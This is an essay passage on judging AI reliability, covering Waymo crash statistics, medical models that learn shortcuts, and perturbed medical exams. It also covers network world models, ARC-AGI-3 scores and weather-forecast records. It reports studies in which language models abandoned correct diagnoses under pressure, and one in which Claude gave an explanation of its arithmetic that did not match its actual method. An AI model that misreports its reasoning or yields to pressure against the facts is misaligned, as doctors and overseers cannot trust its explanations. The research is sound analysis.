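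The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and leaves out motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense city centres. Drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its own cars.

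Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025 (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and divides the crashes into 11 types. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), the largest improvement of any type. It was not significantly worse than human drivers in any type. Waymo (2025) also reported from this study 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

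The latest figures have much the same pattern. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 404. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, 88 against 169, probably because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

Waymo's safety record could reflect its cars being new, since new cars are safer than old ones whoever drives them. To account for this, a study with the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

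### Outside checks

The most thorough independent analysis so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The main difficulty for Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, was that driverless car companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the government, while people often don't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

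They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. The rate per mile was 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo's overall rate for such crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little.

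Waymo and IIHS disagree considerably about how often human drivers crash in some of these cities. The table gives their figures for human-driven vehicles in crashes with injuries, per million miles.

| City | Waymo's figure | IIHS's figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 5.3 |

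The correction for unreported crashes multiplies Waymo's figures by about 1.5, which is enough to explain the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, the rest of the difference probably comes mostly from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gave most weight to the busy districts where its cars were. Waymo's choice is reasonable, because it is easier to avoid crashes in a quiet suburb, but using IIHS's human rate with the correction reduces Waymo's advantage in San Francisco from 90% to about 64%.

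Driverless cars are also often empty, which lowers their injury rate regardless of how well they drive. Nearly half the Waymo cars in IIHS's sample had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used federal data on driverless cars from several companies to estimate the effect. Among fairly severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with people in them raised the 28% to 44%, so the empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not a car is occupied, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes, which is a good answer, at least for the overall result.

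The outside researchers still depend on the companies for much of their information. Waymo supplies the mileage, and the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only 7. Jang attributes this to how the operators describe the crashes. IIHS's researchers may have been harder to mislead than the model, but they too had to judge severity from what the companies wrote.

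Waymo also publishes its mileage voluntarily, and its competitors mostly don't. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that nobody can calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. Waymo's figures are therefore weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

### Why deaths are still too few

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the 3/p rule to driverless cars. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their report, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

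Waymo's total was within 4 million miles of this by the end of June 2026, but it doesn't meet the condition. In January 2025, somebody died when a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo had done nothing wrong, but human drivers' figures also include people hit while waiting at a light, so a fair comparison has to count this crash.

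Human drivers in the four cities Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than Kalra and Paddock's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At this rate, human drivers would have been in roughly 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million Waymo miles that IIHS studied. Waymo's cars were in none, but average human drivers would also have had about a 33% chance of being in none.

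Human drivers would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its combined total for deaths and serious injuries is about 3, so if that count is complete, the number of fatal crashes is probably between 1 and 3.

| Fatal crashes involving Waymo | Share of the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
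|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.4% to 93% |
| 2 | 33% | 4% to 121% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% to 147% |

With two or three fatal crashes, the data could not rule out that Waymo's cars are as deadly as human drivers or somewhat worse. Small improvements are even harder to confirm. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% reduction in deaths would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, and chance could easily shift either number by 7.

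There are other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Drinking, phone use and speeding by drivers are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars avoid all three. In a simulation of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Much the same crashes cause serious injuries and deaths, so it would also be strange if serious injuries had fallen by 95% and deaths had not fallen at all. These arguments are persuasive, but they rely on knowledge of how people die on roads as well as on the number of miles driven.

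Even a firm result would not settle how safe driverless cars need to be. Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a driverless car could beat that average and still be less safe than a careful person. But a RAND study cited by Waymo found that releasing slightly safer cars early would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. People also accept human drivers largely on their record, though nobody understands in detail how their brains work either.

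### Where the record applies

The record comes from a limited set of places and roads. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets but not motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. According to Quartz, analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. However, Waymo (2026) reports that in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a new city for the company, injury crashes were 86% below the human rate. This is some evidence that its performance carries over to unfamiliar streets, but not to snowy winters.

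The record also reflects the work of Waymo's staff, who can advise a car from a remote office when its software can't reliably interpret a situation. Waymo says the car remains in control of its driving, and outside auditors agreed. But Waymo can't credit the software with the whole record, just as the imagined hospital couldn't when its pharmacist was quietly correcting the doses.

Software updates are a harder problem, because the 271 million miles combine many versions. If miles driven by earlier versions didn't count, the 3/p rule would require about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that a new version was no worse than people. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so that would take less than four weeks. For fatal crashes it would take about 136 million miles, or eight months, and by then the company would almost certainly have changed the software again.

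Waymo defends pooling data from different software versions by saying that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking, and that most of its miles are recent. Nearly a fifth of the total dates from April to June 2026. Pooling is sensible if each version is at least as good as the one before, but the record can't show that about a new update before it is released. Waymo says that the crash figures aren't meant to show that its cars are safe enough, and that it relies on separate tests and a safety case before releasing new software.

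### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something hit the Waymo car. This is fair because police records of human crashes work the same way. But if a driverless car made two other drivers swerve into each other, that crash would not appear in the figures.

Cars can also do harm without crashing. San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 incidents in 2023 in which driverless cars from Waymo and its then rival Cruise got in the way of emergency crews. If a blocked fire engine arrives too late, traffic data won't include the people harmed in the fire.

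In autumn 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights at least 19 times, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district recorded more violations. In December the company issued a recall, which for such cars usually means another software update. State school transport officials estimate that human drivers also pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, so the Austin reports show a defect but not that Waymo cars are worse than human drivers. The violations after the November update suggest that Waymo's engineers had not fully understood the cause when they first tried to fix it.

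Other recalls are closer to failures of understanding in the cars themselves. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A second Waymo hit the same pickup a few minutes later. The company told regulators that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup wasn't facing the way it was moving. The direction a vehicle faces is usually a good shortcut for predicting where it will go, but here it was misleading. Anyone who understands towing knows that the pickup will follow the tow truck.

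Cruise's worst accident was similar. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then pulled over, as its designers intended after a collision. This is normally safer than blocking a lane, but the car had not registered that she was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different kind of failure. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. By Waymo's account, the cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them correctly that day. But some sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. The cars could apply the traffic rules adequately, but Waymo had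 failed to consider what would happen if all the lights went out together.

Waymo argues that its cars would not have such low crash rates if they couldn't handle most of the challenges that human drivers meet in a lifetime. This is true of challenges that come up regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. But an event that affects a whole city counts as only one trial, however many miles the cars drive between such events. Waymo has not yet driven through a major earthquake in San Francisco. By the formula used for the railway brake, ten earthquakes without trouble would show only that the chance of failing in the next one is below about 26%.

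## Experiments that change the test conditions

Anyone with access to a model can change its inputs and quickly run it again, whereas Waymo can't stage an earthquake to test its cars. Researchers keep the task the same, change one condition, and compare the results. Some changes, such as a new scanner or a reworded question, shouldn't affect the answer. Others should, and a system will respond to them reliably only if it has learned what the answer depends on. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that in medical tests, a score based on final answers doesn't show whether a model relied on the right evidence.

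A score can drop for reasons other than poor understanding. The change may make the task harder for everyone or introduce a new misleading clue.

### Models that learned about the hospital

A simple experiment of this kind could have shown that the pneumonia model linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The hospital records listed 46 facts about each patient. A researcher can take one record, switch asthma from "no" to "yes", and see whether the predicted risk falls. This works even if the model is a neural network that nobody can read. However, somebody has to think of testing asthma. The readable model that Caruana and his colleagues published in 2015 had similar but less well-known patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The experiment also shows only how the model responds. To find out what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care, a hospital would have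 had to withhold it from them.

Chest X-rays provide a clearer example, because researchers could test the same network on X-rays from other hospitals. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

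A network could also tell the Mount Sinai pictures from the NIH ones more than 99.9% of the time. Recognizing the hospital was a useful shortcut, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai pictures showed pneumonia and only about 1% of the NIH ones did. Roughly 91% of all the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the others came from the NIH. If a program ranks the pictures by hospital alone, it correctly orders 73% of random pairs of one picture with pneumonia and one without, and ties on another 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86 without using any information about the lungs. The network had presumably learned something about pneumonia too, since it still did much better than guessing in Indiana.

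The best-known failure of a model in hospital use is Epic's sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic, whose software holds patient records for much of the United States, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model to predict it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model gave alerts for 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis, and it missed another 1,709 cases. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the 843, so most of the correct alerts gave them little new information.

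The Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently from Epic, which had relied on billing records, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole drop. A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues (2024) suggests a more basic problem, that the model was largely detecting doctors' own suspicions. The model's AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53, close to guessing, for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. In 2022 Epic released a new version that depended less on doctors' orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

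### Exam questions with the right answer removed

Language models now get nearly full marks on many medical exams. GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correctly answered 95.6% to 97.2% of 793 questions from the Japanese licensing exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the newer GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 171 of 172 specialist questions in both Spanish and English. Several other models' answers to the remaining question, which dates from 2011–12, also differed from the official one.

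In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models depend on recognising a familiar answer. They took 100 multiple-choice questions based on the American medical licensing exam and replaced the right answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. DeepSeek-R1 got 63 of these 68 right in their original form and 57 in the altered form. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 from 55 to 29. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers, although the article's text and table differ on which model lost how many.

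The medical facts hadn't changed, so Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models were matching patterns. That may be partly right, but they didn't test any doctors on the altered questions, and people also tend to find questions of this form harder. The method comes from *None of the Others* (2025), in which some models did worse than random guessing. One explanation it offers is that they had learned during training that "none of the others" is rarely correct, which would be a shortcut based on how people write exams. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, had the smallest drops. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found that nearly all the models it tested did much worse when no answer was correct and they should have declined to choose one.

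A more drastic change is to remove the answer choices altogether. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, did this with 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and asked another model to mark the written answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses can explain only part of this. If a model knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses the rest from four choices, its expected score is

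50.9% + 49.1% / 4 ≈ 63.2%

The other 19 points must come from something else. Models may have ruled out some of the choices or recognised the right one, as students do. Some exam questions are also too vague to answer without their choices, and the marker may have rejected answers that were right but worded differently.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed the models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen many of them before. But they were about as accurate on the questions they couldn't reconstruct as on the ones they could, so memorisation probably doesn't explain much of their success.

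*AusClinBench* (2026) separates missing knowledge from poor reasoning by asking each question about current Australian medical policy twice, first without the relevant clause and then with it. In 20.1% of 3,398 combinations of model and question, the model was wrong without the clause and right with it. In only 2.4%, it was wrong both times. This suggests that most errors on this kind of question come from missing facts, which a hospital can supply. However, the results depended heavily on how the questions were marked. Converting nine questions to a list of possible answers reduced the apparent reasoning failures on them from 107 to 16.

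### Pressure, typing errors and real users

Newer models still change their answers for bad reasons, though less often than older results might suggest. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added contradictions to 40 patient descriptions. In five of these cases, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement while DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max kept theirs. All four changed only about 5% of their judgements about which patients were urgent under stress. Outside medicine, *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors lowered GPT-5's average score from 74.0 to 64.7 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 78.6 to 74.4.

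A model that diagnoses more accurately isn't necessarily better at keeping a correct answer under pressure. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes models that first gave the right diagnosis and then faced growing pressure to change it, including appeals to authority. GPT-4o and Claude were among the best at the first diagnosis but changed it fairly easily, while Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 did well both at diagnosing and at keeping the correct diagnosis.

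These errors are more dangerous because the models can seem just as sure of themselves when they make them. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) looked at open models' correct answers to questions from a Spanish medical exam. The models were no less confident when they had rejected one of the wrong choices for a bad reason. Written explanations can also be misleading. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems. Adding an irrelevant detail to the problems reduced the share of sound explanations from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the explanations remained just as coherent. A doctor who relies on a model's confidence or the quality of its prose may therefore get no warning of an error.

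Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2025) compared how well language models assessed medical problems on their own and when members of the public used them. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. This was partly because people left out important details and sometimes ignored good suggestions. Newer models may ask better questions, but an exam score would not measure this, because the exam supplies every relevant fact at the start.

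### Taxi routes with detours

Medical questions are hard to mark fairly, and nobody has a complete description of medicine to compare with a model's answers. So some researchers test models in small worlds whose rules they know completely. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets.

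The researchers generated millions of routes as lists of directions, such as "north, north-west, east", and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. Each received a start and a destination it had not seen together. The network trained on shortest routes gave a valid route 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns chosen at random, as if the driver had met roadworks, and let the networks continue. The table shows how often each network still produced a valid route.

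| Turns replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on the best routes failed when it had to leave them. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's result that a system may need data from changed conditions to cope with change. The second network's random routes supplied such data because they went through places that a sensible route would not include.

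Vafa and colleagues had expected trouble because legal turns are a poor test of whether a network has learned the map. In their example game, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks them at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without using any information about the board.

They therefore tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even the map for the network trained on random routes contained nonexistent streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the network made them. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. The network also often allowed different continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same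 destination, although where a taxi can go next doesn't depend on how it got there. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same network and reached a different conclusion. They found internal signals for nearly all the intersections, and showed that for most streets the network linked the correct two intersections. When they moved the signal for the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination, the network chose the final turn as if the taxi were there, so it was using this internal map. The network also had a kind of compass that favoured turns towards the destination.

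According to the researchers, the network had a good map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on it. Signals for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network and can interfere with one another. Interference was worst when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This situation made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of one of the harder tests. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position or removed the noise around it, illegal turns became much less likely.

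This is good evidence that a network can have a coherent internal map even when the reconstructed map is incoherent. But the detailed analysis covers the network trained on random routes, which coped fairly well with detours anyway. It doesn't show that the network trained on shortest routes had an equally good map. A passenger is in the same danger whether the network's map is wrong or the network has lost its place on it, though engineers might be able to fix the second problem without teaching the network any new streets. Under the working definition, a network understands Manhattan only to the extent that it can still find its way after a change, however good its map is.

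### Orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law of gravity. They compared the network to Johannes Kepler, who in the 17th century could predict the paths of the planets but couldn't explain them. Isaac Newton's law explained them and also applied to problems that Kepler's rules did not cover.

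They simulated millions of solar systems and trained a network to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it briefly on a new task, which was to give the force on a planet. In our own solar system it received 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest badly. For other solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

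m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In some of them the distance didn't appear at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

The network would be good enough for an almanac, but not for deciding how hard to fire a space probe's engine. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, though, because the comparison model received the planets' masses directly, while the network had little chance to learn them from the orbits. A planet's own mass has very little effect on its orbit, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. That difference in information doesn't explain why the distance disappeared from some of the formulas.

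*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the result to how the researchers set up the training. They had divided space into thousands of numbered intervals and treated each number as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. According to *From Kepler to Newton*, a network of the same general type still learns only to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did, if its design represents nearby positions similarly and stops small errors from building up. It learns Newton's forces when the design also restricts its attention to the immediate past. If so, the original result came from one way of training a network and doesn't show a limit on what networks can learn. But it still shows that a network can make nearly perfect predictions without having learned a usable law.

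Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. After training networks to predict legal moves, they had the networks reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had kept the distinctions needed to predict legal moves and blurred others. Beckmann and colleagues saw this in the taxi network too, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar internal signals. This helped with the original task, because a taxi that confused two such intersections could still make a legal turn. But the same confusion could send an ambulance to the wrong place if someone used the network for dispatch.

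### Definitions without the ability to use them

People usually infer understanding from a few well-chosen questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand things in ways that people don't, they could pass an exam designed for people and still fail at tasks that any person who passed it could do. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

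"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could use concepts they had defined correctly. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. A model that had defined a concept correctly then had to recognise examples of it, produce one, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. The paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 for recognition, but it uses a scale where 1 is equivalent to guessing, which is wrong half the time, so the models gave wrong answers about 27.5% of the time.

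In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme. It then completed such a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", but when asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. A person would be very unlikely to give this combination of answers.

The overall figures are harder to judge because people didn't take the same test. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they support this with examples, not a measured comparison. Teachers know plenty of students who can recite a definition but not apply it. Some of the answers counted as correct are also debatable, since they depend on expert opinions about which psychological biases appear in Reddit posts. The researchers tried a stricter test that also required a model to recognise several examples correctly, but passing it was only slightly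 better evidence that the model would get the next ten right.

They also asked each model to judge examples it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half of the editing tasks. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are probably a poor guide to current models.

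### A test that was hard for six months

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in March 2026. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation keeps some of the games private so that companies can't train on them. People can solve all the games. The best AI model scored 0.5% in March, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September under the foundation's standard conditions.

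This is strong evidence against the view that the March result showed such models could never handle new situations. It is also a reason not to rely on the altered medical exams of 2025 to describe today's models. But a high score on unfamiliar games doesn't show that a model will detect when a hospital has changed its scanner. A player learns the games by making harmless mistakes, whereas a system that gives drug doses has to be right about a new kind of patient the first time, or at least detect that it can't give a reliable answer.

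On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Because the model was the same, the 37-percentage-point difference came from the software. Tests of how well a medical model performs when conditions change should therefore include the software that the hospital will use.

### Several mechanisms behind one answer

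Some of these results are easier to explain if a language model has several ways of doing the same task. Queloz and Beckmann, who argued that a doctor can't avoid asking what a model understands, have gathered studies of what happens inside such models. A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains many mechanisms that read from a shared internal state and add their results to it. Some mechanisms are accurate and others are crude. No central part selects which to use, so the answer depends on their combined effect.

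Two of the studies concern Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is near 92 and another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, though neither would be enough alone. In the other study, researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked what other symptom to check for. Claude's answer was disturbed vision. This is a good symptom to check for because hers suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the researchers found an internal signal for that disease. When they suppressed the signal, Claude's answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts. So the diagnosis contributed to the original answer, at least in this case.

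In other cases a crude mechanism determines the model's answer. Researchers trained an older model, GPT-2, to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It did this reliably, but partly by associating certain actors with good or bad reviews, and swapping one actor's name for another's often reversed the classification. Other models contain a mechanism that correctly identifies whether an argument is logically valid, but they may still reject a valid argument because its premises sound absurd. In a study of models balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

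This makes a single wrong answer difficult to interpret. The model may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. The model may also apply the knowledge in the wrong place, as the taxi network did, or a cruder mechanism may outweigh it. Sometimes the model needs more time to work through the problem. More training might supply missing knowledge, but a change to the surrounding software might be enough to give the model more time.

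A single right answer is also hard to interpret. Suppose a sound mechanism is right in about 99% of ordinary cases and a shortcut in about 95%. One correct answer then multiplies the odds that the system uses the sound mechanism rather than the shortcut by only 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.04. Even 20 correct answers in a row multiply those odds by only about 2.3. An experimenter learns much more from a case where the shortcut usually fails. If the shortcut is right only 20% of the time there and the sound mechanism is still right about 99% of the time, one correct answer raises the odds about fivefold.

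That calculation assumes the model uses the same mechanism every time. If it uses a sound mechanism for some patients and a shortcut for others, the experimenter has learned mainly about cases like the one she tested. She needs to repeat the experiment with many kinds of patient, and may again have trouble deciding which kinds matter.

Queloz and Beckmann accept that human minds also contain many competing processes, but they think people coordinate theirs more reliably than current models do. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but it had used a different method. Most of the detailed evidence comes from fairly small models, and researchers can only approximately reconstruct how even these work, so larger models may be better coordinated. Until someone checks whether they are, a doctor who asks a model to explain its diagnosis may get a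 correct explanation that is unrelated to how the model reached the diagnosis.

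## Weather forecasting with and without the physics

Weather forecasting is an unusually clear test of whether a system needs the science of its subject. A physics-based model and a learned model can forecast the temperature for the same place and hour, and within days forecasters can compare both with the measured temperature. They can repeat the test every day in hundreds of thousands of places, which gives them large samples even of rare events. A forecast also doesn't change the weather, whereas the decision to put pneumonia patients with asthma in intensive care changed how many of them died.

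A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change. Its builders must approximate anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud, but they know which laws the model follows. A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather, usually without any of those equations. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

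### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied nearly all the models' training data. Weather beyond one of these values counted as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent tests, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

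Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it is for). All three learned models were also better than HRES on wind. On the records alone, HRES was more accurate at nearly every lead time. The pattern was the same in 2018, though forecasts from only some of the models were available for that year.

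The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, as if softly capped near the most extreme value in each place's training data. HRES's error hardly changed with the margin for cold records, and its tendency to underestimate heat and wind records was much milder. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to learned models essentially interpolating between past weather patterns in their training data, while the laws of physics still hold at temperatures nobody has recorded. Like the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested, the learned models tended to be wrong about the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data.

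### Why a forecast of the average misses a record

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that this was a comparison between two different kinds of forecast. Developers train models like GraphCast to make the squared error as small as possible. Suppose tomorrow's highest temperature is equally likely to be 40 or 44 degrees. If a model forecasts f, its expected squared error is

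½(40 − f)² + ½(44 − f)² = (f − 42)² + 4

This is smallest when f is 42, so a perfectly trained model will forecast 42 degrees, a temperature that won't occur. If a city opens cooling centres only when the forecast is above 43 degrees, it will leave them closed on every such day, including the half that reach 44. A probabilistic forecast would give a 50% chance of going above 43 degrees, which is probably enough for the city to open them.

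HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so in this example it would forecast either 40 or 44. That explains why HRES forecasts about the right number of records and the learned models too few, but it explains less well why HRES was more accurate on the records themselves. If the run gives 40 or 44 at random, then on days that reach 44 it is right half the time and 4 degrees too low the other half. On average it is 2 degrees too low, like the learned model, but its root mean square error is √8, or about 2.8 degrees, compared with the learned model's 2. HRES must therefore have had better information about the record days or have tended to forecast higher temperatures.

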